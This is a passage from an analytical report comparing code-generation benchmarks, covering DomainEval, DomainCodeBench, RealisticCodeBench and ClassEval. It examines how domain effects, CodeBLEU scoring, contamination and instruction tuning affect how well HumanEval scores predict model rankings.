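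GPT-4o-mini computed the square root as `int(discriminant**0.5)`, which works for 64. But Python first converts the discriminant to a floating-point number, which keeps about 16 significant digits and can't exceed roughly 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. In a common size of RSA key, N has 617 digits and the discriminant can be about as long, so the conversion fails and the program stops with an error. The reference solution calls `math.isqrt`, which finds the exact whole-number root of an integer of any size. Some answers from the DeepSeek and Qwen models contained similar errors.

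GPT-4o-mini got the algebra right but missed that RSA numbers are enormous, which the description only implied by mentioning RSA. The same line of code would have passed a HumanEval-style problem with small test values.

In the system domain, none of the 12 models solved a task that involves reading a Linux computer's memory use from the output of the `free` command. GPT-4o-mini took the figure for shared memory from the wrong column. It also didn't set the language of the output, so its search for the right line could fail on a computer set to another language. Both mistakes concern how `free` behaves, which a model can't work out from a description of the function.

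### Splitting each score into model and domain

Zhu and colleagues observe that all the models share the same pattern of strong and weak domains. Their table allows a more exact statement. Suppose that each score is the sum of three parts:

score = model's mean + domain effect + remainder

The model's mean is its average over the six domains. The domain effect is the domain's average over all models minus the overall average of 53.4. It is +29.0 for computation, +8.1 for network, +5.8 for basic operations, −6.7 for visualization, −15.9 for system and −20.3 for cryptography. The remainder is what is left of the score after subtracting the other two parts.

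| Model, in cryptography | Model's mean | Predicted score | Actual score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.9 | 43.6 | 43.0 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 53.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 | +6.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 40.8 | 20.5 | 12.0 | −8.5 |

Differences between domains account for 88% of the variance across all 72 scores, and differences between the models' means account for 9%. Neither explains the remaining 3%. Most of the spread is therefore common to all the models. For example, GPT-4o-mini's 43% in cryptography is almost exactly what one would expect in that domain from a model of its general ability, even though it scores 90% in computation.

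The remaining 3% of the variance is about what chance would produce. A model's score on a domain with 100 tasks is noisy, and some of that noise ends up in the remainder. Given the number of tasks in each domain, noise alone would make the remainder about 4% of the variance if the models' errors were independent, and about 2% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5 because the models attempted the same tasks. DomainEval therefore provides little evidence that particular models suit particular domains. The clear exception is Llama-2-13b-chat, which accounts for almost two fifths of the remainder. It scored 11 points above its predicted score in computation and well below it in system and cryptography.

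The scores by domain don't show why the same domains are hard for the models. The cryptography tasks may be harder for human programmers too. The models may also all know too little about cryptography, since they learned largely from public code, which contains far more data analysis than attacks on RSA. In either case, a team working on cryptography can expect lower scores from every model, and switching to another model of similar general ability would probably not help much.

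Even a large domain effect doesn't change the ranking of models if they all share it. One can check this by comparing the models' scores in one domain with their average scores in the other five. The rank correlation is 0.79 for cryptography and 0.76 for the system domain. GPT-4o-mini has the highest mean and comes first or joint first in all six domains at pass@1, so anyone who picked it on its general score would have made the right choice for each domain.

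These correlations are partly due to the highest- and lowest-scoring models. Without GPT-4o-mini at the top and Llama-2-13b-chat at the bottom, the correlation for cryptography falls to 0.63. Qwen2-72B has the second-highest mean but is only fifth in cryptography, four points behind DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a model less than a tenth of its size. That gap is only four tasks, and its standard error is nearly 7 points if the errors are independent, so it is too small to show which of the two is better at cryptography.

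Zhu and colleagues don't report HumanEval scores for comparison. The average of five domains has an advantage over HumanEval as a predictor of the sixth, because the tasks in all six come from the same pipeline and sit inside real projects. The results make it plausible that a good general benchmark can rank models for an unfamiliar domain, but they don't show whether HumanEval can.

### What else a domain score contains

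The high computation scores look suspicious. CodeLlama 13B, which is Llama 2 13B with further training on code, beats Llama-2-13b-chat by 15 points in both the system and cryptography domains. In computation, however, it scores 80.3% and Llama-2-13b-chat scores 80.9%. Training on code should help with numerical programming too, so something other than programming skill may be producing many of the successes.

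Models may score well on computation because they memorised the code. The tasks come from projects such as NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn, which are among the most widely used Python libraries, so the models had probably seen their source code many times. Lenient tests are another possible explanation. The pipeline pairs a function with every test that calls it, even if the test is meant to check something else. DomainEval has no deletion check like that of Allamanis and colleagues, so a wrong function may pass in some of its tasks. Function length does not explain the scores, because the reference code in computation is longer than in any other domain, averaging 63 lines with its context against 34 to 42 elsewhere.

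Each domain's tasks also come from only 11 to 19 projects. Functions from one project tend to resemble each other, so 100 tasks from 19 projects are weaker evidence about cryptography in general than 100 tasks from 100 projects would be. Scores varied enough between the 58 projects in the previous section that a different selection of projects could have changed some of these averages considerably.

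The domain labels are rough as well. The cryptography projects include freqtrade, a program for trading cryptocurrencies, and the system projects include three libraries for reading or writing Excel files. A low score in a domain may therefore come partly from code that doesn't fit the domain's name.

The banned keywords affect the system domain most. The preprint of *DOMAINEVAL* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists all 36 in an appendix. The list, meant to keep dangerous code from running, excludes functions that delete files or kill processes. But it also excludes any function containing `open(`, `.read(`, `os.path.` or `shutil.`, which are ordinary ways to open and read files, handle their paths and copy them, so much of everyday system programming is missing. Since file handling is familiar to most programmers and common in public code, the remaining tasks may be harder than typical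 system code, though nobody has measured this.

Flawed descriptions could also make a domain look harder than it is. If Qwen2-72B omits a detail that the tests require, all 12 models are likely to fail. Agreement between the models can't reveal such errors, because they lower every model's score. A study in *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is somewhat reassuring about machine-written descriptions in general. Developers compared GPT-4's descriptions of 275 functions with ones that other developers had written. They preferred GPT-4's version in 30 cases and the human version in 9, and found both satisfactory in the other 236. GPT-4's worse descriptions sometimes left out necessary details, such as the value of a setting. Qwen2-72B is a different model, and Zhu and colleagues report no similar check, so descriptions could still account for part of the low scores in specialised domains.

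### Calling a cryptography library and writing one

DomainEval takes its six domains from BigCodeBench, which Zhuo and colleagues published in 2024. Zhu and colleagues report that models did well at cryptography on BigCodeBench but poorly on DomainEval. They consider these results compatible because BigCodeBench tests whether models can solve problems by calling existing libraries, while DomainEval tests whether they can write the functions inside such libraries.

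The RSA task supports this explanation. Someone who encrypts a message with a library needs to know which function to call and what to pass to it, and public code contains many examples to copy. They never have to compute the square root of a 600-digit number. Someone writing the library needs to know how it works internally. If this explains the difference, the label "cryptography" isn't enough to choose between the scores, and an online shop's developer who needs to encrypt customer data should trust BigCodeBench's result, while a maintainer of an encryption library should trust DomainEval's.

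Models don't always find it easy to call a library, however. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) tested 240 programs that DeepSeek Coder, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote using cryptography libraries in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many mistakes that Python would let through. Only 56 of the programs, or 23.3%, compiled. The three models again performed about equally, succeeding on 20, 18 and 18 of their 80 attempts each. The prompt mattered more than the model. Code compiled 35% of the time after a plain request, but less than 7% of the time when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step. Models seem to call cryptography libraries well in the settings they have seen most often, which probably include Python.

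### Are the same domains hard elsewhere?

Models scored higher on computation than on cryptography and system code in DomainEval, but numerical code may not be inherently easier. In EvoCodeBench, eight models, also from 2023 and 2024, solved 24 to 35% of system tasks but only 7 to 12% of tasks in scientific engineering, a domain that overlaps with DomainEval's computation. EvoCodeBench's 25 projects were all less than six months old when the team collected them, so the models were much less likely to have seen the code. This strengthens the suspicion that familiarity raised DomainEval's computation scores, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

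EvoCodeBench also compares each model with the others within a domain, which removes any effect that all models share. For a model with score P, the measure averages (P − Q)/P over the scores Q of the other models. GPT-4 received −28.6% in the Internet domain. The team calls this domain "strange" to GPT-4 and suggests that its training data contained less code of this kind. But GPT-4 solved three of the domain's 15 tasks and six of the seven other models solved four, and a difference of one task is too small to support an explanation based on training data.

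*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) used newer models and much larger tasks than DomainEval. It gave coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands over many steps) a requirements document and an empty folder, and asked them to write a complete Python library. The score was the share of the original library's tests that the new library passed. The benchmark tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 104 libraries in nine categories. Average scores were lowest for machine learning (10%) and networking (17%), while system tools averaged 33%, among the better results. This nearly reverses DomainEval's order, putting numerical work at the bottom.

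The same additive split divides the variance in these scores more evenly, with 44% from models and their agent software, 41% from domains and a remainder of 15%. The model share is larger partly because agents can fail in ways that have little to do with writing code. GPT-5 averaged only 22%, largely because it often stopped to wait for a user's reply that never came. The larger remainder might reflect specialities that models now have, or just chance, since some categories have as few as five libraries. Category scores can differ by 20 points even for the same model. In web development, which has ten libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 37%, 44% or 57% of the tests depending on which of three agent programs ran it, although its overall score stayed within a point of 40% in all three.

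*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that models struggle with the same tasks. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, had to rebuild 200 existing programs from their documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. None reproduced any program completely. The models largely agreed on which programs were hard. Small command-line tools such as fzf were among the easiest, and the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter were among the hardest. Complexity explains this order better than subject matter does, and it may also explain some of DomainEval's domain effects.

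When models are closer in ability, their ranking can change with the kind of work. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of developers' command-line sessions into tasks and tested eight models from the first half of 2026 on 200 of them. Average success still ranged widely, from 87.5% in setting up software environments to 28.1% in improving performance. No model led in every category. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score, 62.5%, but Kimi K2.6 beat it in scripting and automation, 46.9% to 37.5%.

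The eight models' overall scores were within 14 points of each other, while the mean scores in DomainEval spanned 23 points. When general ability varies less, chance and domain-specific strengths of the same size are more likely to change which model comes first. Chu and colleagues also compared their scores with those on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks written by experts, and found a correlation of only 0.20. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so scores on one benchmark could predict scores on the other fairly well or not at all. A team choosing among the leading models would need many more tasks from its own kind of work than any of these benchmarks has in a single category.

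## Twelve application domains with human-written descriptions: DomainCodeBench

DomainCodeBench makes it possible to test whether HumanEval can rank models for a particular domain, a question DomainEval left open. It has 2,400 tasks in 15 programming languages, with descriptions written by professional developers. Zheng and colleagues introduced it in *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?*, which they posted in December 2024 and presented in 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. They report that the best models on general tests don't consistently do best in particular domains, which they call "performance decoupling".

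The evidence for this has a large weakness because Zheng and colleagues didn't run the models' code. They scored it with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference solution.

### From popular topics to 2,400 tasks

Zheng and colleagues identified the most popular kinds of software by topic mining on active technical websites. The twelve resulting domains are blockchain, cloud services, data analysis, deep learning, desktop applications, distributed systems, enterprise applications, games, the internet of things, mobile applications, robotics and web development. They divided each domain into subdomains, mostly by framework or platform. Games, for example, are split by engine, such as Unity, Unreal and Godot. For each subdomain, they selected highly starred GitHub projects that use the framework.

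The DomainCodeBench team then chose 200 functions per domain by hand. They kept functions that implement the application's own business logic or call domain-specific libraries, and skipped general-purpose code such as sorting routines and data structures. Choosing by hand makes the labels more trustworthy than DomainEval's. But HumanEval should predict performance best on the general-purpose code they skipped, so the results may understate how well it predicts performance on a whole project.

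The descriptions came from 24 developers, two per domain, each with more than five years' experience in that domain. One developer described each function, the other checked the description against the code, and they discussed any disagreement. The new wording keeps a model from recognising a task by its original comment, but the solution is still on GitHub in a popular project that a code model has probably seen.

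In the main experiment, each model received only the function's description and declaration, with no other part of the project. This format is close to HumanEval's, though the functions come from real applications.

### The scores

The December 2024 version of the study gives results for eleven models from 2023 and early 2024, while the conference abstract gives the number as ten. The table shows CodeBLEU scores (0 to 100) for three of the domains and the average across all twelve.

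| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | Average of 12 domains | Blockchain | Games | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.5 | 40.4 | 46.8 | 41.1 | 46.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.8 | 24.8 | 32.2 | 19.0 | 27.1 |
| CodeLLaMa 34B | 52.4 | 41.1 | 48.9 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 50.6 | 43.3 | 52.8 | 39.7 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 45.1 | 40.0 | 49.0 | 34.1 | 42.0 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 45.1 | 37.9 | 41.7 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
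| CodeLLaMa 13B | 42.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 35.7 | 44.4 |
| CodeLLaMa 7B | 39.6 | 37.9 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 42.8 |
| StarCoder | 34.8 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 35.9 | 30.5 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.2 | 36.4 | 34.7 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 31.1 | 34.1 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 31.9 |

DeepSeekCoder 33B comes first in ten of the twelve domains, although it is 33 points behind GPT-4 on HumanEval. GPT-4 leads in the other two, games and mobile development. Models with the same HumanEval score can also differ a good deal within a domain. DeepSeekCoder 6.7B and StarCoder2 15B both score 45.1 on HumanEval, but DeepSeekCoder 6.7B is more than 7 points ahead in blockchain and mobile development and about 2 points behind in games and deep learning.

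Scores also vary within domains. In enterprise software, the nine open models average 39.8 on supply chain management and 31.6 on human resources. In data analysis, they average 42 on code for dask, a library for large datasets, and 25 on code for the statistics library statsmodels. A team that uses statsmodels would therefore learn little from the data analysis score. The gap between the two libraries is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest domain averages, 45 for blockchain and 34 for web development.

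The absolute values of these scores can't be compared with HumanEval scores. A CodeBLEU of 43 doesn't mean the model solved 43% of the tasks, and the study doesn't report how many it solved.

### How far the rankings come apart

The rank correlation between models' HumanEval scores and their domain scores is lowest for games. The next table shows the calculation for ten models, leaving out GPT-3.5. Models with equal scores share the average of their ranks.

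| Model | HumanEval rank | Games rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLLaMa 34B | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 4.5 | 9 | 20.25 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 4.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| CodeLLaMa 13B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| CodeLLaMa 7B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| StarCoder | 8.5 | 5 | 12.25 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 8.5 | 3 | 30.25 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 10 | 10 | 0 |

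The squared differences add up to 100, so rho is 1 − 6 × 100 / (10 × 99), or 0.39. (The exact formula for tied ranks changes this by less than 0.01.) For the average of the twelve domains, the squared differences add up to 20, so rho is 0.88.

In the other domains, rho is 0.91 for data analysis, 0.90 for distributed systems, 0.82 for desktop applications, 0.79 for both enterprise and mobile applications, 0.78 for the internet of things, 0.77 for robotics, 0.74 for blockchain, 0.70 for web development, 0.64 for deep learning and 0.62 for cloud services. These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.97 for the average and −0.3 to 0.8 for games.

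A correlation of 0.88 is too high to call "decoupling." HumanEval scores put these ten models in nearly the right order for the twelve domains combined, at least as measured by CodeBLEU, and in roughly the right order for most single domains.

Games are an exception mainly because of one engine, Unreal. On Unreal tasks the four StarCoder models score between 40 and 42, while the CodeLLaMa and DeepSeekCoder models score between 25 and 35, the reverse of the usual order. Among the nine open models, the correlation between HumanEval and games is 0.16, but it rises above 0.8 when only the other engines are averaged. CodeLLaMa also gets worse on Unreal as it gets larger, from 34 for the 7B model to 27 for the 34B one. Larger versions of a model are rarely that much worse at programming, so the form of their answers may have lowered their scores.

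A broader benchmark would not have predicted the games ranking either. The average of the other eleven domains has a correlation of 0.13 with games, which is lower than HumanEval's.

GPT-3.5 affects the correlation much more than Unreal does. It is second on HumanEval but last in every domain, averaging nine points below StarCoder2 3B. Adding it to the other ten models cuts the overall correlation from 0.88 to 0.48. Whether HumanEval predicts the order of the models therefore depends largely on whether one trusts the CodeBLEU scores that put GPT-3.5 so far below a three-billion-parameter model.

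HumanEval is less useful for choosing a model. DeepSeekCoder 33B is the best model in nearly every domain, but GPT-4 has a higher HumanEval score. A team that picked GPT-4 for that reason would score an average of 3.2 CodeBLEU points below the best model in each domain, while a team that used DeepSeekCoder 33B for everything would score only 0.3 below. Among the nine open models, CodeLLaMa 34B beats DeepSeekCoder 33B on HumanEval by 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164, which is well within chance. DeepSeekCoder 33B does better than CodeLLaMa 34B in eleven of the twelve domains.

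There are some signs of specialisation. Splitting the variance in the ten models' scores as for DomainEval attributes 47% to domains and 38% to models, leaving a remainder of 15%, compared with 3% for DomainEval. More than half of this remainder comes from mobile applications and games, where models from the same family deviate in similar ways. All four StarCoder models do worse in mobile development than expected from their averages, and all four do better in games. Random error wouldn't normally push a whole family in the same direction. The four models' training data could explain the pattern, but so could a shared coding style, since CodeBLEU is sensitive to style.

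### What CodeBLEU rewards

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, designed the score to improve on BLEU, which treats code as ordinary text. It is the average of four parts:

CodeBLEU = 0.25 × (BLEU + weighted BLEU + syntax match + data-flow match)

The weighted part counts the language's keywords, such as `return`, five times as heavily as other words. The syntax match is the share of the reference's syntax tree that also occurs in the new code, ignoring names. The data-flow match compares where each variable gets its value.

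In one example from the CodeBLEU paper, a correct answer differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. Its syntax and data-flow matches are both 100, but the different name lowers BLEU to 75.71 and weighted BLEU to 76.46, so its CodeBLEU score is 88.04. In another example, the code has a wrong type, uses an undeclared variable, and lacks a closing brace. It wouldn't compile, yet it scores 69.73, which is higher than every average CodeBLEU score in DomainCodeBench.

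Correct code can score much lower than 88 if it solves the problem in a different way. For this reason, *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses tests as its main measure and CodeBLEU only as a supplement. Mistakes can also break a program without lowering its CodeBLEU much, and *LLMs for Generation of Architectural Components* (2025) gives wrong imports and swapped variables as examples.

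*MATCH* (Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues, 2025) measured how well CodeBLEU identifies working code. It compared the CodeBLEU scores of Codex's answers to HumanEval problems in four languages with their test results. The rank correlation was 0.32 in Python, 0.31 in Java, 0.27 in JavaScript and 0.16 in C++. CodeBLEU is a poor guide to whether a single program works, and it seems worse in some languages than in others. This matters for DomainCodeBench because its domains use different languages. Unreal games, for instance, are mostly written in C++.

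Averages over many tasks are more reliable, since some of the errors cancel out. *CONCUR* (2026) had 23 models write multithreaded Java programs for 115 problems and used a program checker to search for faults such as deadlocks. The rank correlation between the models' pass rates and their average CodeBLEU, calculated from its results, is 0.64. The four models with the highest pass rates also had the four highest CodeBLEU scores. But Zephyr 7B, which solved 4 of the 115 problems, had a higher CodeBLEU than Llama 3.3 70B, which solved 57. GPT-5 solved 77% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 68%, but their CodeBLEU scores were nearly the same, at 57.6 and 57.9.

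CodeBLEU has so much error that it can easily hide a ten-point difference in how often two models succeed. In DomainCodeBench, DeepSeekCoder 33B and GPT-4 differ by only three points of CodeBLEU, which is not good evidence that either model writes working code more often.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU doesn't fully show whether code runs or passes tests, but they give three reasons for using it. Projects in the twelve domains have intricate dependencies and need particular platforms, so installing and running them would take an enormous effort. The projects' own tests may not cover everything a function does. And running 2,400 tasks for every new model would take too long to be practical.

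These are real obstacles, especially for games and robots, and DomainEval largely avoided them by staying with Python libraries. Later benchmarks have taken on more of the work. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) runs tests on whole applications, though for only 38 projects. *DSL-Bench* (2026) checks the correctness of each task across many domain-specific languages, which are small languages made for one kind of job. If Zheng and colleagues had run even 20 of the 200 tasks in each domain, it would have helped them show how far their CodeBLEU rankings could be trusted.

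### GPT-4 against models that only continue text

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are chat models, trained to answer requests. The nine open models appear to be base models, which just continue text. Their names lack the "Instruct" label of the chat versions, and their HumanEval scores are those of the base versions.

Base and chat models may produce different sorts of answers. A base model trained on GitHub tends to continue code in the style of the projects it has seen, and it may even reproduce a memorised function, which would get a perfect CodeBLEU score. A chat model is more likely to add checks, comments or an explanation. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) warns that scoring only the extracted code can disadvantage models that give long explanations or several alternatives. This might explain GPT-4's modest results, and faulty code extraction might explain GPT-3.5's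 very low ones.

*CONCUR* gives some reason to doubt that CodeBLEU penalises chat models in general. The best chat models had the highest CodeBLEU scores there, and StarCoder2 and CodeLLaMa had the lowest. But *CONCUR* asked for complete programs and extracted the code from every answer in the same way, which left less room for differences in format.

The HumanEval side of the comparison has a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues took their HumanEval scores from *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024), which tested 51 models on HumanEval and on new problems that GPT-4 had derived from it. In that study, the base version of DeepSeekCoder 33B scored 50.6 on HumanEval, and the instruct version scored 78.0, within six points of GPT-4. Anyone who wanted to give the model instructions would use the instruct version. The large gap that makes DeepSeekCoder's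 lead surprising therefore comes partly from comparing a chat model with a base model.

Xia and colleagues, who ran all the code, also found that this gap depends heavily on the task. One of their sets has 100 problems that come with helper functions, as code in a real project usually does.

| Model | HumanEval | Problems with helper functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.5 | 69 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B Instruct | 78.0 | 66 |
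| DeepSeekCoder 33B (base) | 50.6 | 63 |

On HumanEval, the base model scores 33 points below GPT-4 Turbo, the version of GPT-4 in both studies. When helper functions are available, it scores only 6 points below, and with 100 problems even that gap could be chance. Xia and colleagues suggest that developers train instruct models mostly on self-contained code, so these models get less training in using existing functions. If so, HumanEval exaggerates their advantage over base models for project work, and the two may be close, as DomainCodeBench reports. But the result doesn't support the idea that the base model is better.

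### What the models didn't know

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's functions with the originals to find out why models fail. They found five causes, and most failures had more than one.

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The model lacked information about the rest of the project | 97% |
| It didn't know the relevant third-party libraries | 77% |
| It didn't fully understand the domain's algorithms or procedures | 66% |
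| It misunderstood the description | 50% |
| It was weak in some feature of the programming language | 1% |

One task, from accounting software, is to write a function that raises an error if any company has more than one account of the type "Current Year Earnings". The original code runs a single database query that groups accounts by company, using the internal function `_read_group` and the project's own identifier for this type, `equity_unaffected`. GPT-3.5 instead wrote a loop over `self.accounts`, a list that doesn't exist in the project, and looked for the type under its English name. The loop's logic is sound, but no one could have guessed `equity_unaffected` from the description, however well they knew accounting or Python.

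The 97% is therefore mostly due to the experiment not showing the models any part of the project. Weakness in a language feature played a part in only 1% of the failures, so GPT-3.5 rarely lacked the skill that HumanEval mainly tests, turning a clear description into valid code. However, half of the failures involved a misunderstood description, and GPT-3.5's unusually low scores make it an odd choice for this analysis.

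According to the conference abstract, adding domain-specific knowledge to the prompt improved the models' performance by around 38%. The tables in the December 2024 version show smaller gains. When the prompt listed every function that the original solution calls and included the code of those defined in the project, the average CodeBLEU of eight open models rose by 4 to 8 points, or 12 to 21%. The two versions must have measured the gain differently.

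Both figures probably overstate the benefit to a developer. A list of the functions that the solution calls reveals part of the solution, and a developer about to write the code doesn't have that list yet. The list also contains words that raise the CodeBLEU score when the model repeats them. The prompts draw only on the project and the solution. *KOCO-BENCH* (2026) criticises DomainCodeBench and similar benchmarks for providing no separate body of domain knowledge that a model could learn from.

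In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave each open model all the code that precedes the function in its file, much as an editor's autocompletion tool would. DeepSeekCoder 33B gained almost 10 points on average, and the StarCoder models gained 6 to 8. The three CodeLLaMa models scored slightly lower than before, and all four StarCoder models overtook them. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CodeLLaMa's training didn't prepare it well for long inputs.

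This reordering weakens the correlation with HumanEval far more than any change of domain except games. Among the nine open models, the rank correlation between HumanEval and the twelve-domain average is 0.88 when the models see only a description, and 0.29 when they also see the file. Seeing the file makes it easier to imitate the project's style, so CodeBLEU may exaggerate the gains. How style could explain the losses is less clear, since CodeLLaMa had the same style to copy. HumanEval's prompts are short, so trouble with long files doesn't lower a model's score on it.

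## HumanEval scores beside scores on functions and classes from GitHub

Zheng and colleagues scored DomainCodeBench without running any code, so a low score could mean broken code or just an unusual style. In late 2025, two other teams ran models' code against tests on tasks taken from GitHub and compared the results with scores on a familiar benchmark. Scores on the GitHub tasks were much lower in both studies, so the familiar benchmarks overstate how well models perform on such tasks. They also mislead someone comparing models if some models' scores fell much more than others'.

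### Tasks that developers gave to ChatGPT and Copilot

In *RealisticCodeBench*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the kind of code that developers already get from language models. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" or "written with Copilot" and found more than 2,100 pieces of code in five programming languages. They discarded code that was trivial, repetitive or hard to test (for instance, because it relied on external data or earlier steps in a larger program), leaving 376 tasks.

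Models may have seen the original code in training, so the team changed each task. One original function replaces named placeholders in a database query, such as `$username` and `$age`, with numbered ones, `$1` and `$2`. In the adapted task, the caller also chooses which symbol marks a placeholder, and the function returns its results in a different form. GPT-4o drafted a solution and tests for each task, and three programmers corrected them. The team then translated the tasks between Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and C++ where this made sense, which gave 361 tasks in Python and 307 to 346 in each of the other languages. Thirteen engineers then reviewed the tasks, and the team kept those that at least ten engineers thought developers would really give to a model.

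The tasks are more like HumanEval's than one would expect of code from GitHub. All but 12 require a single function, and the prompt contains only a signature and a description. Filtering out hard-to-test code also removed many tasks that depend on the rest of a project. However, the descriptions deliberately omit boundary cases, which HumanEval's docstrings often show in examples.

The table shows pass@1 in percent. Yu and colleagues print exact HumanEval scores for only four of their 12 models and show the rest as points on a chart. The HumanEval scores for CodeLLaMa and StarCoder2 come from Xia and colleagues, who measured the 7B versions.

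| Model | HumanEval | RealisticCodeBench, Python | RealisticCodeBench, Java | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 74.5 | 53.8 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 69.3 | 56.4 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 64.5 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| CodeGeeX4 9B | 82.3 | 54.0 | 37.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 78.6 | 45.2 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 44.9 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
| CodeLLaMa 7B | 39.6 | 43.2 | 22.8 | 33.7 |
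| Phi-3 | 61.0 | 42.7 | 20.2 | 32.3 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 34.8 | 42.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | – | 40.8 | 24.1 | 30.2 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 32.1 | 22.5 | 24.9 |
| ChatGLM 6B | – | 21.8 | 10.4 | 15.3 |

The models average 48% in Python and 31% in Java, though most of the tasks are translations of one another. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because models have seen more Python and its syntax is simpler. The experiment's limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per answer may also have contributed. The Java reference solutions average 55 lines, compared with 35 in Python, so the limit probably cut off more of the Java answers. The models rank similarly in the two languages, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

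### Are some models specialised for HumanEval?

On the chart, eight of the 12 models lie close to a straight line, so their scores on the two benchmarks rise together. The other four, CodeGeeX4, DeepSeekCoder, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, do much worse on RealisticCodeBench than their HumanEval scores suggest. DeepSeekCoder falls furthest, by 33 points. Yu and colleagues think these models may be too specialised for HumanEval-style problems or may perform poorly on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

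Even so, these four models rank in the same order on HumanEval as on the Python tasks. Adding CodeLLaMa and StarCoder2 gives six models with known scores on both benchmarks. Only Phi-3 and CodeLLaMa swap places, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and Spearman's rho is 1 − 6 × 2 / (6 × 35), or 0.94.

That figure overstates how well HumanEval predicts the ranking, because five of the six models score within about three points of each other on the Python tasks. A score of 45% on 361 tasks has a standard error of 2.6 points, so another set of tasks could easily reorder those five. If we average the scores over all five languages, StarCoder2 and CodeLLaMa overtake Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and rho falls to 0.49. HumanEval still identifies the best of the six small models, CodeGeeX4, which leads in every language.

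HumanEval is much worse at predicting how far apart the models are. DeepSeekCoder leads CodeLLaMa by 39 points on HumanEval but by only 2 on the Python tasks. Harder tasks can't fully explain this, because they should lower every model's score, but CodeLLaMa and StarCoder2 score 4 and 7 points higher, respectively, on RealisticCodeBench than on HumanEval. The comparison is slightly uncertain because Xia and colleagues may have tested different versions of these two models.

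A likelier explanation is the extra training that instruct models receive. Xia and colleagues found that the base version of DeepSeekCoder 6.7B scored 45.1% on HumanEval. Yu and colleagues report 78.6%, which must be the instruct version's score, since they preferred instruct versions where they existed. The extra training therefore seems to have added more than 30 points on HumanEval, yet the model is barely ahead of CodeLLaMa on tasks from GitHub. In the previous section, instruction training also helped the larger DeepSeekCoder far more on HumanEval than on problems with helper functions. Running both versions of DeepSeekCoder on RealisticCodeBench would show how much of the gain carries over, but Yu and colleagues tested only one version of each model.

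Contamination could also contribute. Yu and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that a quarter of HumanEval had appeared in its training data, and the Phi team's reports that some of its synthetic training exercises overlapped with HumanEval problems. But OpenAI's models are not among the four that fall unexpectedly far, so this evidence doesn't separate the specialised models from the others. RealisticCodeBench may also favour OpenAI's models, because its tasks come from code that ChatGPT or Copilot wrote, and GPT-4o drafted the solutions and tests.

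Stricter tests and less complete descriptions probably account for some of the drop. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to write a function that checks whether a string is a valid coordinate. Its code checked the format but would have accepted a latitude of 91.5, which doesn't exist. When the researchers added one or two such values to the prompt, it wrote a correct function. A HumanEval docstring might well have included such an example.

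### Classes from old and new repositories

A class is a unit of code that combines data with the functions that work on it, called methods. An online shop might have a class for a shopping basket, with methods for adding an item and computing the total. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) asked seven models to write whole Python classes taken from GitHub and compared the results with scores on ClassEval, a set of 100 hand-written class tasks from 2023. The study didn't run HumanEval, though *The Reality Check*, a summary on Rahman's website, introduces the results with HumanEval as an example of a synthetic benchmark. The results are relevant to HumanEval only because ClassEval is a similar test, with self-contained exercises and simple checks.

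The team built two sets of 200 classes. The "seen" classes come from CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub code that many developers have used to train code models. The "unseen" classes come from repositories created after 31 March 2025, which is later than the models' stated training cutoffs. For both sets, the team kept only projects with a proper licence, at least 10 stars, at least 50 commits (saved changes) and well-organised code. They then excluded classes with complex dependencies and drew 200 at random from the rest for each set.

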